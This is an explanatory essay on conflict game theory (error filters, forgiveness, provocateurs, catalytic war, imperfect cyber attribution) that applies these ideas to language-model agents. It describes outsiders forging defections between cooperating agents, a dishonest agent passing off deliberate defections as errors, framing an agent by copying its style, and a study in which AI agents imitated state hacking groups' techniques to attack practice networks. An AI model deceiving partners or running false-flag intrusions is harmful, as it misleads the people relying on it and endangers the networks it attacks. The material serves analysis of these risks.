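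A filter's threshold depends on an assumption about how often errors occur in a row. Au and Nau calculate that, with a 10 percent error rate, a 200-round game has an 84 percent chance of containing two errors in a row, a 16 percent chance of three and a 1.8 percent chance of four. Their most successful version therefore tolerated four violations of a rule. By the same calculation, random error would produce five in a row in fewer than one game in 500, so a fifth violation is good evidence of a real change in the other player's behavior.

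An outsider can produce the fifth violation deliberately. If it knows the rule and the threshold, it can forge a defection each time B has just seen a round of mutual cooperation. B then counts five violations without a normal move to reset the count, although A has cooperated throughout. This takes more forgeries than it would against tit-for-tat, but by the filter's test B now has strong statistical evidence that A has turned hostile. If the outsider spaced its forgeries widely, they would achieve nothing, because A's normal moves would keep resetting the count to zero.

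Keeping the threshold secret or varying it at random would make the timing harder. An agent could also treat a long run of violations as possible evidence of interference and check with the other player through a separate channel before responding. Au and Nau briefly mention a malicious third party in their suggestions for future work, where they imagine an agent using counter-espionage to learn the third party's plans and improve the filter.

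### How people respond to possible errors

People also become more forgiving when they know that errors can happen. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment in which 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at Harvard. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another. The computer reversed each intended move with a known probability, which was 1/8 in the main sessions and 1/16 or zero in the others. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

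These are the results for games in which cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost:

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which players cooperated | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Players cooperated after their partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Players returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Many players explained afterwards that they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt because the first defection was probably an error. At an error rate of 1/16, the researchers estimated that 24 percent of players used tit-for-two-tats and 42 percent waited for three defections in a row before retaliating. They found no sign that players used win-stay, lose-shift, even in games where two players using it would have had no reason to switch to another strategy. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness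 of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, also note that experiments have found little support for this strategy, although their own mathematical analysis favours it.

Being slow to retaliate earned more points when cooperation was valuable. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that, against the mix of strategies people used at an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for constant defection. When cooperating gave the partner only 1.5 times what the cooperator gave up, constant defection earned the most.

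The experiment covers retaliation and recovery, but the hostile moves were real, even when the player hadn't intended them. The players also knew how often errors happened, whereas an outsider's targets would usually not know how often reports were forged, or even that any were. In the games without errors, players forgave a first defection much less often, and two agents that trust their communication channel are in a similar position. Warning agents that reports may be false could therefore make a first forgery less likely to start a fight, if they respond to the warning as people did. However, doubling the error rate didn't make players more forgiving, and overall cooperation fell by 23 percentage points, so such a warning may offset only a limited amount of interference.

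### What forgiveness costs

In *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) found that the strategies that perform best under noise are generally the most forgiving, but that forgiveness also makes them easier to exploit. With the payoffs used here, a player who always defects averages 1 point a round in the long run against tit-for-tat, 2.33 against generous tit-for-tat and 3 against win-stay, lose-shift, which returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. Cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift would also score 3 points a round, but the defector scores 5 in the first round, so its expected total is higher whenever the game might end.

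Tit-for-two-tats handles permanent defectors well but fails against a player who defects in every other round. That player never triggers retaliation and averages 4 points a round, while its victim averages 1.5. Au and Nau note that an entry called TESTER, which could defect on every other move, beat tit-for-two-tats in Axelrod's second tournament. In the Harvard experiment's games where cooperation was most valuable, a version of tit-for-two-tats that opened with a defection would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, but the researchers found almost nobody using it.

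Filters have the same weakness. Au and Nau warn that a "hypocrite" could play tit-for-tat most of the time and defect occasionally, and their program would treat the defections as noise. A simpler filter might ignore up to four defections in a row and restart its count after each cooperative move. A partner who keeps repeating four defections and one cooperative move would average 4.6 points a round, while the filtering player would average 0.6.

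Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how valuable cooperation is and how common errors are. Dal Bó and Pujals show that when players are patient and mistakes are rare, unforgiving strategies cannot reliably hold their ground in an evolving population, because after a mistake they keep losing what forgiving players recover. But the result applies to very low error rates. In the turn-taking game, Zagorsky and colleagues calculate that permanent defectors cannot invade a population of Forgivers if the ratio of the benefit of cooperation to its cost is greater than

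(2 + *ε* − *ε*²)/(1 − 2*ε*),

where *ε* is the error rate. The ratio has to exceed 2 when errors are vanishingly rare, about 2.3 when they affect 5 percent of moves, and about 2.6 at 10 percent. If forgeries have a similar effect to random errors, an outsider could make forgiveness unprofitable without ever causing a permanent quarrel, simply by interfering often enough.

The possibility of interference also gives real defectors an excuse. Au and Nau took their idea from a British officer's account of trench warfare in the First World War. British and German infantry had been keeping an informal peace when a salvo landed near the British position. A German soldier climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". Au and Nau suggest that the British believed him because the explanation fit how the German infantry had behaved before. But a soldier who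 wanted to break the peace and escape retaliation could have said the same thing.

For a generous player, believing an excuse it can't check has the same effect on deterrence as forgiving at random, so the limit of 1/3 applies to the total probability that a defection goes unpunished. Suppose B forgives a third of defections at random and believes half of the excuses for the rest. If its partner always defects and always blames an outsider, two thirds of the defections go unpunished and the partner averages 3.67 points a round, more than it could get by cooperating. To keep deterring defection, B would have to cut its random forgiveness to offset any added trust in excuses.

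Some participants in the Harvard experiment described a plan to cooperate at first and then defect, hoping their partner would blame the later defections on chance errors. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that at most about 2 percent of players followed this plan, but the players could not talk to each other. Language-model agents can also explain their moves, which gives a dishonest agent more ways to pass off a deliberate defection as an error.

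But believing a true excuse saves a pair of generous players only 2 points per forgery on average. With these payoffs, B has little to gain from believing excuses it cannot test and a lot to lose if A is lying. Au and Nau doubt that any communication protocol can reliably show which moves were errors when the agents don't fully trust each other. If A could provide evidence it could not fabricate, such as a signed record of what it sent, B could excuse the victim of a forgery without also excusing a defector.

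## A provocateur who sends only a public message

A signed record of messages protects an agent against forgery, but an outsider can also provoke conflict under its own name. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, model an extremist who can only make a public announcement. Everyone knows that the extremist wants aggression, and the announcement doesn't change anyone's payoffs, but it can still make both sides more aggressive.

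The two economists had states in mind. One of their examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada. The two clinics could face a commercial version. Suppose a storage company earns fees whenever the first clinic hoards gloves, and knows from its contracts how much hoarding would cost that clinic. The company posts a notice on a public board, urging the first clinic to stock up. Both clinics' agents read the notice and know why the company wrote it.

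### The game before anyone speaks

Two players, A and B, each choose once, at the same moment, between an aggressive action and a peaceful one. These are A's payoffs:

| | B is aggressive | B is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| A is aggressive | −*c* | *μ* − *c* |
| A is peaceful | −*d* | 0 |

Here *μ* is the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, *d* is the damage from staying peaceful when the opponent attacks, and *c* is A's cost of aggression. B's payoffs have the same form. Each player knows its own cost but not the other's. Both costs come independently from the same distribution, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that a cost is *x* or less.

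If A expects B to attack with probability *p*, A gets *μ*(1 − *p*) − *c* on average from attacking and −*pd* from staying peaceful. Attacking is therefore better when *c* is below *μ* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*. If *d* is greater than *μ*, this limit rises with *p*, so a player is more inclined to attack the more it expects an attack. Economists call such actions strategic complements. If *d* is smaller than *μ*, the limit falls as *p* rises, so a player who expects an attack is more inclined to back down, as in the game of chicken. The actions are then called strategic substitutes.

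Provocation works when the two sides' actions are complements, meaning that each side is more inclined to attack if it expects the other to. *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), a Kellogg Insight article on the research, illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's story of an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants a gunfight, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

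With complements, a player whose cost is below *μ* attacks whatever the other does (a hawk), and one whose cost is above *d* never attacks (a dove). Players in between are moderates, who want to match the other's action. If B attacks whenever its cost is at most *x*, A does best to attack whenever its own cost is at most

Γ(*x*) = *μ* + (*d* − *μ*)*F*(*x*).

In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, both use a cutoff that is the best response to itself.

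Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, with *μ* = 2 and *d* = 6. Then 20 percent of players are hawks, 40 percent are moderates and 40 percent are doves. The best-response cutoff is Γ(*x*) = 2 + 0.4*x*, which equals *x* when *x* is about 3.33. Each player attacks with probability 1/3, so both attack in 11 percent of cases and both stay peaceful in 44 percent.

Some moderates attack because they fear hawks. Since a fifth of opponents are hawks, any player with a cost up to Γ(2) = 2.8 attacks as a precaution. That makes attacks more common, which raises the cutoff to Γ(2.8) = 3.12, and so on up to 3.33. Doves have the opposite effect. Because 40 percent of opponents never attack, players with costs above Γ(6) = 4.4 stay peaceful, which makes peace safer for players with slightly lower costs, and so on down to 3.33.

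Baliga and Sjöström (2011) show in *The Hobbesian Trap* that fear can spread to every player when there are no doves to stop it. If costs in this example ran only from 0 to 5, every player would attack, although 60 percent would prefer peace if they could be sure the other side would not attack.

### How an announcement can start a fight

A provocateur joins the game, knowing A's cost but not B's. The provocateur has the same payoffs as A, except that its cost of aggression is negative, so it always wants A to attack. Like A, it wants B to stay peaceful. Before A and B choose, it either makes a provocative announcement or stays silent, and both observe which.

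Provoking B is worthwhile only if it changes what A does. If A's cost is low, A will attack anyway, and a provocation would only make B more dangerous. If A's cost is very high, A will stay peaceful even when B is likely to attack, so a provocation would again only make B more hostile. The provocateur therefore speaks only when A is a moderate who would otherwise stay peaceful but can be frightened into attacking.

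B understands this, so it takes a provocation as evidence that A is about to attack, and it attacks first unless it is a dove. A expects this response and attacks out of fear, which makes B's inference correct. This requires only that both players believe the provocateur wouldn't antagonise B for nothing, even if they don't trust its intentions.

In the example, the cutoffs follow in five steps:

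1. After a provocation, B is certain that A will attack, so B attacks at any cost up to 6. The probability of this is 0.6.
2. A's best response is to attack at any cost up to Γ(6) = 4.4. A provocation can't move a player whose cost is higher.
3. After silence, let A attack at costs up to *y* and B at costs up to *x*. A's best response to B is *y* = 2 + 0.4*x*.
4. Silence tells B that A's cost is either at most *y* or above 4.4. The probability that A attacks is then *y*/(*y* + 5.6), so B's best response is *x* = 2 + 4*y*/(*y* + 5.6).
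5. Combining the two equations gives *x*² + 13*x* − 58 = 0. The positive solution is *x* ≈ 3.51, which makes *y* ≈ 3.41.

The provocateur speaks when A's cost is between about 3.41 and 4.40, or in roughly one case in ten. The outcomes change as follows:

| | Without a provocateur | With a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 11% | 18% |
| Only A attacks | 22% | 26% |
| Only B attacks | 22% | 20% |
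| Both stay peaceful | 44% | 36% |

Mutual aggression can follow either silence or a provocation. Silence contributes 0.341 × 0.351, or about 12 percent, to its probability, and provocations add 0.0995 × 0.6, or about 6 percent. Mutual peace now requires A's cost to be above 4.4 and B's above 3.51, which happens with probability 0.56 × 0.649, or about 36 percent.

A player A with a cost of 4 shows why the fear is rational. Without the provocateur, A stays peaceful and loses 2 points on average, because B attacks a third of the time. After a provocation, B attacks with probability 0.6. A would then lose 3.6 points on average by staying peaceful and 3.2 by attacking, so it attacks, but it still loses more than it would have without the provocateur.

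### Silence makes things worse too

In this equilibrium, the provocateur's silence rules out the moderates with costs between 3.41 and 4.40, all of whom would have stayed peaceful without a provocateur. About 38 percent of the remaining players A attack, compared with a third when there is no provocateur. B becomes slightly more aggressive in response, and so does A. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is the clue.

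Every type of player is worse off with a provocateur, including hawks who share its taste for aggression, because their opponents attack more often. In the example, A's average payoff falls from −1.44 to −1.63. B's falls further, from −1.44 to −1.91, although the provocateur is trying to influence A.

The provocateur often loses as well. In about nine cases out of ten, A's cost is below 3.33 or above 4.4, so A does what it would have done anyway and only B becomes more aggressive. But the provocateur gains enough in the remaining cases to benefit on average. In the example, it would give up as much as 2.9 points, plus whatever it privately gains from A's aggression, to make a provocation.

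A provocateur that doesn't know A's cost takes a bigger risk, because A may stay peaceful while B attacks. Baliga and Sjöström find that this risk is more likely to benefit the provocateur when tension is already high. If the players think the provocateur may be uninformed, they infer less from its silence and are less alarmed by it. But an informed provocateur then has more peace to disrupt, so it speaks more often.

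The mechanism also depends on the message being public. In a private message to B, the provocateur would always choose whatever words made B most peaceful, so B would learn nothing from the message.

Not every troublemaker can use this method. The competing buyer in the original glove example wants both clinics to turn on each other. It would provoke them whatever the first clinic's costs were, so its announcements would carry no information. The storage company's announcements are informative because it suffers if the second clinic empties the store. An outsider who simply wants a fight has to forge evidence, or hope that people respond to provocation for some other reason.

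### Why the players don't just ignore it

The obvious objection is that a provocation works only if its targets respond as the provocateur wants. Baliga and Sjöström quote David Fromkin's 1975 remark about terrorists: "You can always refuse to do what they want you to do."

If only one player ignores the message, that player does worse, because the other still reacts to it. But the basic model also has an equilibrium in which both players ignore it, because neither has a reason to react if each expects the other not to. The model therefore shows only that an open provocation can work between rational players.

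Peace is still possible in principle after a provocation. In the example, B knows from the provocation that A is a moderate with a cost between 3.41 and 4.40. If both players expected calm, B would attack only if it were a hawk, which is 20 percent likely. A would then prefer peace, as it would at any cost above 2.8. The provocateur therefore acts in cases where A would stay peaceful if it could count on B to do the same.

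Baliga and Sjöström give three reasons why the players may still fail to agree on peace:

- **Distrust.** If B suggests calm, A may suspect that B is a hawk who wants it to lower its guard.
- **Cheap appeals.** Every player benefits if the other is peaceful, even a player who intends to attack. An appeal for peace therefore reveals nothing about the speaker's own plans.
- **The cost of looking weak.** A leader who doesn't respond to a provocation may lose support, as Jimmy Carter did during the Iranian hostage crisis.

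To model weakness, they give B an extra reward *R* for attacking after a provocation. If *R* is greater than *d* − *μ*, and the distribution of costs meets some further conditions, there is no longer an equilibrium in which both players ignore the provocateur. Even a B with moderate costs who felt sure A was peaceful would now attack for the reward, and A, knowing this, prepares for it.

An owner who rewards an AI agent for standing up to threats could give it the same incentive that running for office gives a political leader. But owners, unlike political leaders, might be able to prove beforehand that their side will not react to a provocation. In the basic model, it is enough for one side to prove this, although Baliga says in Kellogg Insight that "both sides have to ignore provocation". If A knows that B's behaviour doesn't depend on the announcement, A has no reason to fear the announcement,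 and the provocateur gains nothing by making it. A secret decision to ignore provocations would not have this effect.

### Provocations between India and Pakistan

The model's main real-world case is the conflict between India and Pakistan. In December 2001, militants attacked the Indian Parliament. Baliga and Sjöström describe them as sponsored by the ISI, Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had been stationed while the government tried to suppress militant groups at home.

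The attackers did not need to hide their identities for the provocation to work. After the 2008 attack in Mumbai, Indian officials clearly distinguished the ISI from Pakistan's civilian government, which they thought was not involved. Baliga and Sjöström note that provocateurs become more powerful when their victims can't make that distinction. Models of deterrence under uncertain blame address this problem.

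The model also implies that extremists should stay quiet when their own side is about to attack. According to Kellogg Insight, there was no terrorist activity before the Pakistani army's attack at Kargil in 1999, when the ISI knew the army would act without encouragement. This fits the model, but a wish to keep a surprise attack secret would also explain it. A few cases chosen to illustrate a theory can't show how often provocateurs reason this way.

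### When an expected attack makes the other side back down

With strategic substitutes, the provocateur has no influence. It still wants A to attack and B to stay peaceful, but anything that makes B more aggressive now makes A back down. The provocateur would therefore always send the same message, the one that keeps B calmest, and the players would learn nothing from it.

A pacifist who wants A to be peaceful can manipulate this game instead. The pacifist's public message, which Baliga and Sjöström compare to a peace rally, reveals that A is about to back down. This makes B more aggressive, and A does back down for fear of B. The pacifist's presence leaves A worse off and B better off.

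If the two values in the example are swapped, so that *μ* = 6 and *d* = 2, the pacifist reduces the share of cases in which both players attack from 18.4 to 16.1 percent and raises the share in which both are peaceful from 32.7 to 34.5 percent. Peace doesn't necessarily become more common with other values, because the pacifist makes one player more peaceful and the other more aggressive.

Whether two agents' aggressive actions are complements or substitutes depends on what they are competing for. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2016), two players bargain over a resource and either can challenge the current division. Challenges are substitutes if conflict is very damaging or moving first brings only a small advantage. The players may also be unsure which situation they are in. A provocateur can still succeed when there is a small chance that B will back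 down in response to aggression, and this chance even makes provocation more attractive. If B is very likely to back down, A has too little to fear and the provocation fails.

### A provocateur on each side

Suppose the actions are complements again and B has a provocateur of its own, who knows B's cost and wants B to attack. In the original example, each provocateur now speaks when its own player's cost is between about 3.52 and 4.27. Both players attack in about 21 percent of cases, up from 18 percent with one provocateur, and both stay peaceful in about 33 percent, down from 36 percent.

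However, Baliga and Sjöström note that, for some distributions of costs, peace could be more likely with two provocateurs than with one. When B's provocateur stays silent, A learns that B is not one of the moderates who were ready to be provoked. A then has less reason to fear an attack by B after a provocation, so the highest cost at which a provocation can move A falls from 4.40 to 4.27.

### What people did in the laboratory

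In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) tested the model with 200 people in Mexico City. Their game has the same structure, with *μ* = 10, *d* = 85 and costs spread evenly between 0 and 95. In the first half of the experiment, 101 people played in pairs without a third party, 53 played in groups with a provocateur and 46 in groups with a peacemaker, who wanted both players to be peaceful. Everyone knew what the third party wanted. It saw one player's cost and then publicly sent one of two messages, "A" or "B", which were also the neutral labels for the aggressive and peaceful actions.

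Each half had twelve paid rounds. The researchers matched players and assigned roles at random before every round, so the experiment covers the message and the first hostile choice, but not retaliation between the same two players.

Without a third party, players chose aggression 36.4 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent the model predicts. A peacemaker cut the rate to 18.5 percent. With a provocateur, the rate was 33.8 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate without a third party. The model predicts that a provocateur would raise it to more than 75 percent.

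According to the model, the provocateurs should have used what they knew about the player's cost and sent the aggressive message only when that cost lay in the right range, which was about 11 percent of cases. Instead they sent it about half the time, whatever the cost. The players could therefore learn nothing about each other from the messages, but they responded to them anyway. The table shows how often players chose aggression after each message, adjusted for their own costs. The experienced players had first played a full set of rounds without a third party.

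| Sender and message | New players | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateur, aggressive message | 46% | 49% |
| Provocateur, peaceful message | 23% | 37% |
| Peacemaker, aggressive message | 57% | 30% |
| Peacemaker, peaceful message | 15% | 29% |

The provocateurs had no overall effect because their two kinds of message cancelled out. If new players had responded the same way to a provocateur that always sent the aggressive message, aggression would have been about 10 percentage points higher than with no third party. But they might have paid less attention to a provocateur that never varied its message.

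Evdokimov and Garfagnini considered three explanations for the effect of third parties. Strategic communication, the mechanism in the model, doesn't explain it because the messages revealed nothing about costs. Concern for the third party's earnings doesn't either, because players responded to a peaceful message in much the same way regardless of who sent it. The remaining explanation is Schelling's idea of a focal point. A public message draws attention to one action, and each player takes that action because they expect the other to take it too. About 79 percent of players in this game had costs at which matching the other's action was best.

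A public message can create a focal point even if its sender lacks inside knowledge and the right mix of motives. So the competing buyer, whose announcements would be worthless in the model, could still have some influence by publicly suggesting a fight. Peacemakers can use the same effect, but it may not last for them. Experienced players stopped reacting differently to a peacemaker's two messages, but they were still more aggressive after a provocateur's aggressive message than after its peaceful one.

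In *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) avoided the problem of careless provocateurs by giving the role to a computer. The computer followed a fixed rule based on one player's type, and the players knew the rule. In all, 160 students at the University of Birmingham each played once. In the first experiment, 22.5 percent chose aggression without a recommendation and 27.5 percent did with one. In the second, where staying peaceful against an attacker led to a larger loss, 27.5 percent chose aggression without a recommendation and 37.5 percent did with one.

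Neither increase was statistically significant. But with only 40 people in each condition, an experiment like this would usually miss a real effect of 10 percentage points, so the result is evidence against a very large effect but not a moderate one. Khan's rule also differed from the model's because the computer recommended aggression for all moderates, including those who should have attacked anyway. This made its advice less informative than a provocation in the model. Khan suggests that the players may have ignored the recommendation, or found mutual peace attractive because it gave them equal payoffs and the highest combined payoff.

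### Letting the two sides talk to each other

Two players who can exchange their own messages may be able to stop the fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström describe a version of the game without doves, in which everyone attacks if nobody can talk. They then let each player say "Hawk" or "Dove" before choosing. In equilibrium, the fairly tough moderates say "Hawk", while the toughest players and the most peaceable ones say "Dove". Two players who both say "Hawk" keep the peace, since neither can be a true hawk. If their words differ, both attack. If both say "Dove", the peaceable ones risk trusting the other player.

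They can accept that risk only if true hawks are rare. In that case nearly all players are peaceable, and peace becomes almost certain. In a separate experiment based on this version of the game, Khan found that people chose aggression less often when they could exchange messages first.

Talking through a neutral mediator has been less successful. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had pairs of people negotiate over a shared resource. Participants were more sincere with a mediator but reached peace no more often. Neither experiment included a provocateur, and Baliga and Sjöström leave open how far two players could defeat a provocateur by talking to each other.

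## False flags and retaliation against the wrong party

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small or newly armed nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after chemical catalysts, which set off a reaction and are unchanged by it. Unlike Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur, who speaks openly, a catalytic actor can hide and let each side blame the other.

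No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, but an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a 2016 incident that began like one. A site called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter by warning Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. The false report led to a mistaken belief and a public threat, but no attack. It could have had the same effect even if its writer had not meant to provoke a conflict.

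An outsider could also attack both states and make each think the other was responsible, which the essay calls a "double-sided catalytic attack". In one of its fictional scenarios, a non-state group does this to two nuclear rivals. One rival expects worse to come and strikes first, and the other sees the strike as unprovoked. Similarly, if an outsider forges a defection between two tit-for-tat players, one retaliates and the other sees the retaliation as unprovoked.

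### Blaming the wrong attacker

States have blamed the wrong party for computer attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes several cases. In 1998, the US Defense Department discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from its networks through Abu Dhabi. The United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq at the time, so investigators first blamed Iraq, and a US strike team went to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, who do not seem to have been trying to frame Iraq.

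Other attackers have framed someone on purpose. According to American authorities, the Russian military intelligence agency GRU attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. The GRU wanted to escape blame, so it only had to make investigators unsure. An outsider who wants to start a fight must plant more convincing evidence, because the victim has to be confident enough to strike back.

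### How sure a defender has to be

Baliga and colleagues model this decision. One defender faces several possible attackers, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then receives a noisy signal of whether an attack happened and who was responsible, and it chooses whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal can mislead the defender in three ways:

- **False alarm.** The defender perceives an attack when there was none.
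- **Detection failure.** The defender misses a real attack.
- **Misidentification.** The defender notices the attack but suspects the wrong party.

The defender gains *y* from retaliating against the guilty party and *y* − 1 from retaliating against an innocent one, where *y* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is the probability that the suspect is guilty, retaliation is worth

*βy* + (1 − *β*)(*y* − 1) = *y* − (1 − *β*)

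on average. The defender should therefore retaliate only if *β* is greater than 1 − *y*.

In a hypothetical example from the paper, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In any period, it is equally likely that Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody has an opportunity to attack. These are the chances of each signal:

| What happened | No alarm | Alarm pointing to Israel | Alarm pointing to Saudi Arabia |
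|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel attacked | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia attacked | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran's *y* is 1/4, so it has to be more than 75 percent sure before it retaliates. In equilibrium, Israel takes 4/5 of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 1/2. After an alarm pointing to Israel, Bayes' rule gives the probability that Israel is guilty:

(4/5 × 2/3) / (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 16/21, or about 76 percent.

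This is just enough for Iran to retaliate. In the other 24 percent of such cases, Iran punishes Israel for a Saudi attack.

The attackers in the model gain nothing when the defender punishes someone else. Suppose instead that Saudi Arabia profited whenever Iran struck Israel. Saudi Arabia would then have a reason to attack more often, but if it took more than 8/15 of its opportunities, Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt would fall below 75 percent and Iran would stop retaliating. This limit protects Iran only if Iran knows that Saudi Arabia is a likely culprit. An outsider the defender has never considered does not lower its confidence. In the glove deal, the first clinic's agent suspected only the second clinic, so the competing buyer faced no such limit.

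The model covers the false signal, the wrong belief and the retaliation, but not the spiral, because an innocent party never strikes back. A defender that expected a spiral would take the added losses into account. If Iran lost 5 points instead of 1 for a mistaken strike on Israel, it would need to be more than 95 percent sure that Israel had attacked before it struck, and it would ignore the alarm.

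### When better detection makes things worse

Baliga and colleagues show that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. After any alarm, the defender suspects that attacker more and the rest less, so the rest run a smaller risk of retaliation. Better detection can start the same process if it makes the defender less sure who is responsible.

Suppose Iran becomes able to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi. An Israeli attack produces an alarm pointing to Israel with probability 2/3, as before, and an alarm pointing to Saudi Arabia with probability 1/3. The consequences follow in three steps:

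1. If both countries attacked as often as before, an alarm pointing to Saudi Arabia would be correct only 5 times in 13, or 38 percent of the time. Iran therefore stops retaliating after these alarms.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer has anything to fear and takes every opportunity to attack. This lowers Iran's confidence in alarms pointing to Israel to 8/13, or 62 percent, so it stops retaliating after those as well.
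3. Israel now takes every opportunity too.

An attack happened in 43 percent of periods before the improvement and happens in 67 percent after it.

Better evidence can also weaken deterrence. In the paper's second example, the United States faces a single attacker, North Korea, and retaliates after some signs of an attack even though they might be a false alarm. American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, which appears in one of every four attacks. When the code is missing, the United States suspects a false alarm and becomes less willing to retaliate. North Korea knows this and raises its probability of attacking from 1/4 to 1/3.

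These are the general results, assuming that attackers know how good the defender's information is:

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| It detects more attacks that it can attribute correctly | Never weaker |
| It has fewer false alarms | Never weaker |
| It detects more attacks, and is as good as before at identifying those it detects | Never weaker |
| It stops noticing attacks that it could not attribute confidently enough to punish | Never weaker |
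| It detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify | Can be weaker |
| It refines evidence that was already strong enough for retaliation | Can be weaker |

A change that weakens deterrence can also make it harder for an outsider to provoke a war. Before Iran's detection improved, it punished Israel for a Saudi attack in 5.6 percent of periods. Afterwards it never did, because it had stopped retaliating altogether. In the North Korean example, attacks became more common, but the chance that the United States retaliated after a false alarm fell from 12.5 to 5.6 percent. How a defender should weigh these two effects depends on whether it has more to fear from real attackers or from being manipulated into attacking an innocent party.

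### Who makes a good scapegoat

Baliga and colleagues extend the model to let one attacker imitate the others. The attacker does best to imitate a party that is already aggressive, because the defender will readily believe that party did it. Less obviously, it also does best to imitate a party whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against a party is more convincing when that party's own attacks nearly always leave such evidence.

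China is often a convenient scapegoat. In 2009, researchers traced GhostNet, a worldwide intrusion into government and commercial networks, to China, but they could not rule out that another state had operated from there to mislead them. The same doubt can protect guilty Chinese hackers, who can claim that someone framed them. In the early 2000s, intruders stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from US military networks, and investigators traced that operation to Chinese addresses too. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says there was no retaliation because it is hard to establish who is behind an attack.

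An AI agent with a recognisable way of working would be easy to frame. An outsider can copy its style, though not a cryptographic signature, and the resemblance gives other agents a reason to trust planted evidence against it.

### AI agents that copy a hacking group's habits

Investigators often identify hacking groups by their habits, such as which tools they prefer and how they move through a network. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes profiles of more than 140 groups. The profiles help defenders recognise an attacker, but an impostor can also use them to copy a group's habits.

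*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely AI agents could follow these profiles. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group that usually has state backing. The researchers gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the profile of one of five such groups and told them to break into one of two practice networks. One was modelled on a technology company and had about 20 machines. The other, which the study calls the military network, had about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency.

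A second AI agent defended the network. It had 30 minutes to prepare, then both agents worked at the same time for about five and a half hours. The defender ran either on the same Claude model or on alias2-mini, a smaller model from the security company Alias Robotics. With five groups, two networks and two defenders, there were 20 runs.

The attackers succeeded in all ten runs on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time. They took over an average of 4.6 machines against Claude and 9.8 against alias2-mini. On the military network, where barriers separated the parts, they took over no machines in nine of the ten runs. In the tenth they took over two, but only after the defender's session had ended.

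The researchers then compared what the attackers did on the company network with MITRE's profiles. The table shows precision, the share of an agent's techniques that appear in the profile of the group it was imitating.

| Group imitated | Country | Techniques observed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | Russia | 41 | 80% |
| APT28 | Russia | 45 | 71% |
| APT41 | China | 42 | 64% |
| APT44 | Russia | 42 | 60% |
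| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 38 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that false-flag operations will become "trivially accessible" to anyone with access to a suitable model. But high precision doesn't show that an attack looks like the work of one particular group, because groups share many techniques. The agents also used only 4 to 34 percent of the techniques in each profile that were possible on these networks. They started every run by scanning the network and guessing passwords. Several of the real groups use custom malware or try to cover their tracks, but none of the agents did either. The researchers report that the agents' traces bore "little resemblance" to the profiles and were too generic to tell the groups apart.

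An outsider may not need a perfect imitation, though, if it waits for a tense moment when the defender already suspects a rival. Suppose the defender thinks the rival is four times as likely as everyone else combined to be behind an attack. It then finds techniques that are three times as likely to come from the rival as from anyone else. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, so the defender is 92 percent sure. If AI agents let everyone use those techniques equally well, the techniques no longer help identify the attacker, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. The defender is still 80 percent sure, which would be enough for Iran in the earlier example.

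The study covers only the false signal, because the defenders never had to name the attacker or strike back. They could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. All the results come from a single attacking model, which also drafted the analysis of the logs that a person then checked. The four lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which also developed the software that ran the agents.

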